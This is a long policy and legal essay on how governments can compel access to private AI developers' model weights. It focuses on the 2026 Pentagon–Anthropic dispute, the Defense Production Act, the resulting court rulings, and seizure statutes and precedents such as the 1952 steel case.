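# When a state can compel access to a private AI developer's model weights

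## Model weights and the ways a state can get at them

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and uses the result to produce the next fragment of a reply. To train the model, developers run huge quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly until its predictions improve. Anyone who has the finished weights, along with suitable code and chips, can run the model and alter it.

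Most American developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights secret. They offer hosted access, in which customers send requests over the internet to servers the developer controls and never receive the weights. The developer decides who may use the model and for what. A government that wants more than the developer's terms allow has to persuade, pay or compel the company. Access is compelled when law or a credible threat leaves the developer no acceptable way to refuse.

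### What a copy is worth

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect weights from theft, and its reasons for focusing on weights are also reasons for a state to want them. To rebuild a model from scratch, a rival needs the computing power, training data and techniques that went into it; RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the structure of the weight file may reveal, and enough chips to run the model. The holder also escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans, which operate on the developer's servers.

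For something so expensive, the file is small. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights (engineers also call them parameters) comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or two terabytes.

The disk maker Seagate (2026) announced in March that it had drives of up to 44 terabytes in production. One drive would hold about twenty-two such models. Larger models also fit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each make about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The version that Moonshot AI put online takes up only about 1.56 terabytes because the company stored the numbers at lower precision, roughly four and a half bits each.

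RAND considers the size of model weights an advantage in defending against theft, since a security team is more likely to notice terabytes leaving a network. But size offers no protection against an official with a valid order, who can require the company to copy the file and then carry the disk out of the building.

Running a model takes more than a copy of its weights. In the summer of 2026, a user on Moonshot AI's download page reported running Kimi K3 with free public software on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The user had first tried a different public program, which failed on the same chips because of a fault in how it loaded the weights. In the successful attempt, the weights filled about 103 gigabytes of memory on every chip, and the system was ready thirteen minutes after launch. With 54 requests running at once, it produced about 147 tokens (word fragments) a second,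 or under three per request. That would be enough for a small team of analysts but not for a whole ministry. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). Kimi K3 also came with published instructions, which a secret model would not. A state holding a secret model's weights would want the developer's own inference code, the software that loads the weights and answers requests, and probably the engineers who wrote it.

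Keeping a model current takes far more than running it. The French developer Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a weight file, which its holder can use at once, from the know-how behind it, which gives the capacity to build the next model. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a copied model falls behind as its developer builds better ones. The know-how is also much harder to seize, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and the heads of staff.

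### Six things a state may want

"Getting the model" can mean any of six things: information about it, a chance to test it, hosted use on the state's own terms, a changed model, a copy of the weights, or control of the company. A law that covers one of these may not cover another. To illustrate the differences, suppose a company called Larkfield has 900 employees, one unreleased model on its own servers, and terms of service that forbid customers to use the model for choosing military targets. The defence ministry in Larkfield's country wants to use the model for that purpose.

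Suppose first that the ministry asks only for information. Larkfield hands over its safety test results, a description of its training data and perhaps a list of customers and their prompts. Officials now know what the model can do and who uses it, but they still cannot query it.

Testing lets a state find out what a model can do, and how much it learns depends on the level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expressly includes the weights in white-box access, and adds an "outside-the-box" category for such things as source code, training data and versions of the model without its usual refusals. Black-box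 testing cannot cover everything a user might type, so inspectors have a sound technical reason to ask for the weights, and a power to test can expand towards a power to obtain them. Custody keeps the two powers separate. If the ministry's inspectors study the weights on Larkfield's machines, through an interface that does not allow copying, they can report their findings without taking a copy of the weights.

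Hosted use on the state's terms lets the state put the model to work. Larkfield removes the clause on targets, and the ministry starts sending requests. But Larkfield still hosts the model and can update it, limit the ministry's use or, if relations get bad enough, switch the service off.

Deployments sometimes fall between hosted use and the state having its own copy. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The two sides had agreed to this beforehand, and OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a shared resource for scientists from three laboratories. A machine cannot run a model without loading its weights, so the weights must have been on a government computer, whatever the agreement allowed the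 laboratory to do with them. A state that already has the weights on its own computer has much less left to demand than one that has only used the model over the internet.

Rewriting the contract may also fail to give the ministry what it wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a company, imagines a defence department that wins its fight over terms but finds that the model still refuses requests, because training built the refusals into the weights. The ministry would then need Larkfield to make a changed model. Unlike records, test access and weight files, which already exist, a changed model requires skilled work on a product that the government may not be able to specify. jhallard considers it unclear whether existing American law lets the government compel a company to make a new product.

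With a copy of the weights, the ministry can run the model on its own chips and, if it has people with the skill, retrain it to stop refusing requests. It can do this without Larkfield learning what the model is doing, and Larkfield cannot switch the copy off. But the ministry has no claim on whatever Larkfield builds next.

A state that takes control of the company may also get its next model, since it can appoint directors, replace the chief executive and set the research programme, but this depends on the staff. jhallard argues that a government can install the management it likes but cannot make researchers stay or try, and that a coerced lab would fall behind its rivals as its best people left. The essay is a thought experiment, so this decline is a guess, but there is some evidence for the point about staff. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages in the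 tens of millions of dollars and, by jhallard's account, had still not regained a place among the top American labs in early 2026. The essay also gives a serious counterargument, which is that every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and the further that goes, the less a lab depends on people who can leave.

These six kinds of access do not rank neatly from least to most useful. A ministry with the weights on a disk but no engineers could well be worse off than one with hosted use and Larkfield's willing help.

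### Blocking power

A state may also be able to stop a developer from releasing, exporting or selling a model. This blocking power differs from all six kinds of access because it gives the state nothing to use. If the ministry forbids Larkfield to sell its model abroad, Larkfield loses revenue, but the ministry gains no file, service or new knowledge of the model. jhallard's closest category is "regulatory coercion", the selective use of measures such as permits, tariffs and export controls. jhallard considers it mostly destructive, useful for slowing a company down but poor at improving anyone else's models.

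Officials can still use the power to block sales as leverage. Faced with a ban on its main product, Larkfield might offer the ministry early testing, or a contract without the clause on targets, in exchange for permission to sell. The ministry would then gain access under a law that only lets it refuse permission.

### Legal power, practical leverage and six questions

A state can seek a company's model weights through legal power, or through practical leverage that leads the company to give them up to avoid trouble. Legal power rests on a statute, a court order or a similar authority, and a company can often argue before a judge that officials have not met its conditions. Practical leverage requires no authority over the model. A government may be a large customer, and it issues the visas on which many researchers depend, grants permits for power supplies and data centres, and can press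 chip makers about whose order to fill first. Governments often use both together. In its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, for example, the US Department of War both threatened to invoke a 1950 law on defence production and cut the company off from defence work.

jhallard works from the assumption that a government will find a way once the stakes are high enough, if necessary by changing the law. That may be right in the long run. It skips over what the attempt costs, though, and the cost varies enormously. A secret order that one official can sign is cheap. A seizure that the owner contests in open court, with the press watching, is expensive and may fail. Six questions bring out the difference between one power and another:

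1. What can the state demand? A power over customer records does not extend to a weight file merely because the same company holds both.
2. What triggers the power? It might be a war, a declared emergency, a criminal investigation, a finding about national security or simply an official's request.
3. Who authorises it: a head of government, a minister, an agency acting alone, or a judge?
4. Is the demand secret? A company under a gag order cannot warn its customers or look for allies.
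5. Can the company refuse or appeal, and must it comply while the appeal runs? For weights the timing is close to decisive. A court that sides with the company a year later can order officials to return a disk, but nobody can prove that they kept no copy.
6. What does refusal cost, and what does compliance pay? On one side there may be fines, prison or lost contracts, and on the other a fee, compensation or nothing.

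A power can be easy to trigger but reach very little, or it can reach a whole company but be so conspicuous that governments hardly ever use it.

### Developers who publish their weights

A state has little need to compel access once a developer publishes its weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. RAND excluded such models from its study of theft because securing any particular copy has no value after publication. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 at the end of October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so any ministry can download them, including a hostile neighbour's. A state that wants to prevent this has to block the release before the upload. Government authorities did see Large 4 early, but by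 invitation, during a testing period that Franzen described as lasting about three weeks before the planned release and also including developers and security specialists.

Open publication has not made compelled access irrelevant at the frontier, because the strongest models are still closed. When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it acknowledged on the Kimi site that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In blind comparisons of coding answers that Mistral published in October, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 on 78% of prompts. Even after a developer publishes one model, a state could still demand much else, including the unreleased successor, the records of its hosted customers and the company itself.

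## The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

The US Department of War, still widely known as the Pentagon, already had Anthropic's Claude when it set out in autumn 2025 to change the terms on which it used the model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. These undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Anthropic delivered each model to the department or one of its main contractors, so the weights were already on machines Anthropic did not control. Once the model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Any change meant training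 a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before accepting it.

Anthropic limited the Pentagon's use of its models by contract. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and relied on the Pentagon to comply.

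### From a contract clause to a threat

The autumn talks concerned a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

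On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the request to one supplier a requirement for all of them. His memorandum on AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services. The department had 180 days to comply, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, kept exchanging draft clauses into March, and their emails stayed polite even as the public dispute escalated. Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

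The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, the department would immediately name it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and cut it off from defence work. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could have been sincere, since the department would have been declaring the same company both a security risk and essential to national security.

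Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company received the formal papers, dated 3 March, on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

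No DPA order followed, and neither the president nor Hegseth mentioned the Act in announcing the break. The government never explained why it changed its approach, but it probably chose the designation because it was easier. The designation excluded Anthropic without requiring anything else from it, while a DPA order would have depended on an interpretation of a 1950 law that no court had tested.

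### What other developers agreed to

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because Anthropic's competitors had accepted its terms. By late February, Rozenshtein wrote, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted those terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was writing about a rival on the worst day of the dispute, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract provided.

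A contract is the simplest way for the government to get access to a model, because it requires no emergency, presidential finding or judge, but the developer can refuse. The consequences of refusing depend on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. With several comparable models on sale, the department could do without a developer that refused. It has less leverage when one developer has something the others lack. In February the president wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks its executives were discussing collaboration with the White House, and the press was reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

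Whether the other developers' contracts count as compelled access is harder to say. Developers that signed before 24 February faced no known threat and may have had no objection to the terms. A developer negotiating after 27 February had seen what happened to Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that officials had meant the punishment as a public example, presumably to other AI companies and defence contractors. If she was right, later signatures are weaker evidence of what those developers would have accepted freely.

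### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Three parts remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III pays firms to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

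Hegseth was almost certainly threatening to use Title I of the Act. Its main section, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president require a company to put defence contracts ahead of all its other work whenever he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also make a company accept such a contract if he finds it capable of performing. These government orders are called rated orders. The section also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks fit.

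Agencies use the priority power all the time, including for software. The allocation power has seen little use outside the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and the coronavirus pandemic, when it redirected medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, described the allocation power's wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching".

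The president can therefore issue a rated order on little more than his own judgement. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot meet its needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I. The statute's wording better fits a narrower reading, under which an order for one department to use one company's model would not need them, because it would not control distribution in the rest of the market.

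The president does not have to use the Title I power personally. A 2012 executive order delegates it to the Commerce Secretary for most industrial goods and services, and Commerce regulations let the Department of War place rated orders itself. Title I has no gag provision, so a company that receives an order can generally discuss it, subject to the usual rules on classified contracts.

Those regulations also let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment (15 C.F.R. 700.13(c)). Both grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the government can withdraw them in a particular case. A company that wilfully refuses without good grounds risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives risk up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer,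 but the prison term and the court injunction that the government can also seek are not. A company that complies is paid its ordinary price, because it may not charge more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, and the Act shields it from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

Title VII, by contrast, lets the government collect information about industry. President Biden relied on it in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, to make AI companies report on their largest training runs, the results of their safety tests, and the ownership and protection of their model weights. The order did not require companies to hand over the weights. Republicans called even this an overreach, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The precedent still makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all.

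Title II of the 1950 Act let the president requisition property needed for defence, with compensation to the owner, until Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953. The DPA still lets a president tell a company whom to serve and in what order, but it no longer expressly authorises him to take the company's property.

### Four demands under Title I

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the day after the February meeting. For each demand, he asked whether the government wanted something the company already sold or something new, because the case for compulsion weakens as the demand departs from existing products.

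The Defense Production Act most clearly supports a demand for priority use of a developer's existing service. Suppose an American developer's servers can answer 1,000 requests a second and the department places a rated order that needs 300. The developer must serve those 300 first, and its other customers share the remaining capacity. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, and a developer would struggle to resist it. The developer's best reply is that the department gains only priority, because a rated order does not entitle the buyer to better terms than other customers get. Priority is of little use for a model that already runs on the department's own systems, as Claude Gov did.

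The Pentagon's actual demand was for the same model without the usage terms. The government can argue that the product is unchanged, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only a clause is removed. If Anthropic invoked its right to insist on regular terms of sale, the Commerce Department could direct otherwise, or the president could use the allocation power, whose text includes the phrase "upon such conditions". Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it offers, that no customer can buy Claude without them, and that the government is therefore asking for a new product.

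Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language slightly strengthened the government's case. The facts that came out in court strengthen it a little more. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its bans and could not see how the department used the model, so deleting the clause would not have changed anything Anthropic built or operated. Anthropic had also already agreed to looser terms for the department than for the public, which makes it harder to treat any one set of terms as inseparable from the product. But the two contested bans had been in the department's policy from the start.

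Forcing Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude would be a much bigger step. The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have also claimed that companies can be forced to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker objects that the Act does not say so, and that if Congress had intended this it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation on items not supplied also supports his objection.

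Courts have their own reasons for caution. Under the major questions doctrine they expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a vast new power, and the Supreme Court had recently relied on it in striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A magistrate judge had also refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though under a much weaker statute than the DPA. I would expect a company to win this one if it could hold out until a ruling. (The DPA's record on AI is so thin that nobody should be very confident.)

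A retraining order would also raise a First Amendment question, because the government generally cannot force people to express views they reject. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, like choosing what a newspaper prints, then an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would make Anthropic publish opinions it does not hold. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that goes. Anthropic's argument could fail in at least two ways. A court might decide that a model's answers are not its developer's speech, or that they are but military need justifies the order anyway. Rozenshtein regards the question as unsettled. The argument is much weaker against an order that only deletes a contract term, because the model's answers would not change.

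The government might also demand a copy of the weights. A lawyer could stretch Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models to cover the weight files, but the contract talks were about how the models could be used, and the legal commentary also focused on use. The government's case would start from the allocation power. The Act's definition of "materials" includes products and technical information ancillary to their use, and an official could argue that a weight file is one or the other. The developer would reply that it sells the use of a model and has never sold the file, so the order is for "an item not supplied". It would add that Congress let a separate title for taking property lapse, and that reading requisition back into Title I would undo that choice. If the argument failed, the developer could still claim payment for a taking, the constitutional term for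 government appropriation of private property.

This reply looks strong for a developer that offers only hosted access from its own servers, but weaker for a defence supplier. Anthropic was already delivering models to systems it could not enter, and a company that has delivered a model file cannot easily claim that it does not supply one. It would have to rely on the terms of delivery, which presumably let the department run the model but not open, copy or retrain it. Since the government already has the file, those restrictions would depend on its promise to follow them.

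A developer that received any of these orders would have little time to argue. Bullock expected a company to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This approach works tolerably well for a usage clause, which a court can restore, but badly for weights, because the developer can't recover them once they have been copied.

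The department may not have needed to win any of this. Baker observed that the availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result without invoking it. The leverage failed in Anthropic's case, but more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

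### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Before Judge Lin in San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a provision from the defence authorisation law for 2011. The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. A company excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

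Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

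Under section 3252, the danger has to come from an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, hide an unwanted function in it or undermine it in some other way. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. The department's entire case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Its main claim was that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the department tests every new model before using it, and that many software vendors could carry out such sabotage if they wished. Anthropic differed from those vendors in having argued with the department in public.

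Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied Anthropic the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found the designation unlawful under the statute because the department had given Congress no account of less drastic measures and its risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

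The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas put aside the theory that Anthropic could switch Claude off, but said that a concern remained because the model was unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning would apply to every large language model, since all of them are black boxes in that sense. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, relied more on whether Anthropic could be trusted,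 citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse omits the "not", evidently by mistake, since this was the point on which she dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

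The rulings are compatible as readings of two statutes, but their constitutional conclusions are in tension. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional fault in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day in the same dispute. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect, but the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott do not.

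Neither court decided whether the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, because the department never issued a DPA order. Lin mentioned the DPA threat only as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Her March injunction left the government free to take any lawful action available to it before the break on 27 February, including a DPA order if one would have been lawful. Her August judgment may still help a developer that receives such an order after criticising the government, because the developer could argue that the order was retaliation.

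### The Act's renewal

Most of the DPA's powers are temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing them. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the programmes it continued. The government kept using the Act after September, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October on plans to fund more fuel refining under it. In early December, less than a week before the powers were due to expire, there were no reports of a longer renewal.

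A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act's powers to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the priority and allocation powers only to deal with a national emergency that he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. Under those rules, Hegseth would have needed a declared emergency to carry out his threat. This would give developers only limited protection, because the president decides when to declare one. The changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes also leave open Baker's question of whether the Act can make a company build something it does not sell.

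## Emergency seizure: the US steel mills in 1952 and Nexperia in 2025

Congress let the requisition part of the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, so a US president who wants to take an AI developer's property needs other authority. He might cite one of the older statutes that still allow seizure, or rely on the powers of his office alone, as Harry Truman did when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952. The Supreme Court made Truman return the mills, and American courts still start from its reasoning when a president takes something without clear authorization from Congress.

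### The steel seizure

The steelworkers' union called a strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman believed that a stoppage would leave the army short of weapons, so the night before the strike he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government, and almost nothing changed on the shop floor. The owners complied under protest and sued.

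Truman had other legal means. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 could have sent strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act and a section of the 1948 draft law let the president seize property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. They called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

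On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black (Annenberg Classroom). Black reasoned that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no act gave it, and that being commander-in-chief did not let a president take private property at home to keep factories working. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. The dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, thought a president could keep steel flowing in wartime until Congress decided what to do. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure.

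The government held the mills for 55 days because an appeals court suspended the trial judge's order to return them. The seizure did no lasting harm because the owners got back the same furnaces. If the government had seized a file of model weights instead, officials would have had ample time to copy it.

### What Congress has allowed, ignored or refused

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, drawing on his years as a president's legal adviser. Later courts have relied on his opinion more than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's express or implied permission. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events. His power is weakest when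 he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions*.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with one unreleased model, is an American company. The president sends marshals to its data centre to copy the weights, citing only the powers of his office. His lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent, since it has never voted on seizing model weights and its 1947 vote was about strikes. They would probably cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran after the hostage crisis. No statute authorised the suspension, but the Court inferred from related laws that Congress accepted it.

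Larkfield would reply that Congress has addressed seizure by passing several laws, attaching conditions to each, and letting the broadest one lapse. A president who ignored those conditions would be repeating Truman's mistake. Larkfield has the better argument, at least in a dispute over contract terms. Judges might be more willing to allow a seizure if the model were helping an enemy during an attack and there was no time to ask Congress.

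### Statutes for seizing plants

The section of the draft law that Truman did not use is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816 (*Utilization of industry*). The president can use it without a war or a declared emergency. If he decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, he can place an order with anyone whose plant, mine "or other facility" can produce them. The recipient must put the order ahead of all other work. If it refuses, the president may immediately take possession of the facility and run it. Anyone who wilfully fails to give the order priority risks three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

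For orders above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of congressional session, during which either house can block the order. The Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in another statute in 1983, so a court might not enforce this one. The waiting period would still make a large order slow and public.

A weight file fits this wording badly. The closest guidance on whether data can be an "article" is a trade case, *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff statute meant material things and did not include digital models of teeth sent over the internet. That ruling does not bind a court interpreting the 1948 law, and the government could try to avoid the problem by ordering a disk with the weights on it.

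A data centre fits the statute better because it is a physical site, and a developer that trains models there is arguably producing something in it. If Larkfield refused an order, officials could occupy the building and would gain the weights along with the servers. But the power is to run the facility to produce what the government ordered, and copying the weights and leaving would be hard to describe as production. The statute also reaches only a facility of the person who refused the order, and many developers rent their computing from cloud companies. In those cases, the government would have to argue that a rented server hall counts as the tenant's facility.

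Section 4882 of Title 10, *Industrial mobilization* (section 2538 until 2021), contains a similar power. The president can order products "of the type usually produced or capable of being produced" by a company, including things it has never sold. If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or one that officials think could readily be converted to make them. The owner receives a fair rental, and refusing can lead to three years in prison. The wording suits a demand for a retrained model better than anything in the Defense Production Act does, but the power exists only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The section does not mention a declaration of war by Congress, and some judges might not insist on one, since the D.C. Circuit weighed the needs of a military at war when it refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation.

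An older statute in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, which covers suppliers of ships and war material to the Navy, lets the president take over just part of a factory. That would suit an official who wanted one server room, though the text again refers to factories. None of these statutes transfers ownership, so a president who used one could occupy the property but would not own it.

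### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, applies to "property", a much broader term than "plant" or "article". To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then "direct and compel" or prohibit the use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest" in it.

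A weight file would easily count as property, since Treasury sanctions rules include intangible things such as patents and contracts. It is harder to show that a foreigner has an interest in that property. Large American developers have foreign shareholders, among them Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. But under ordinary company law, shareholders own shares and the company owns its assets, so a minority stake gives no interest in the weights. Courts have sometimes looked beyond legal title. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets on the theory that foreigners might have the real benefit of them. If having a shareholder or customer abroad were enough to create a foreign interest, the law would cover nearly every large company in the country.

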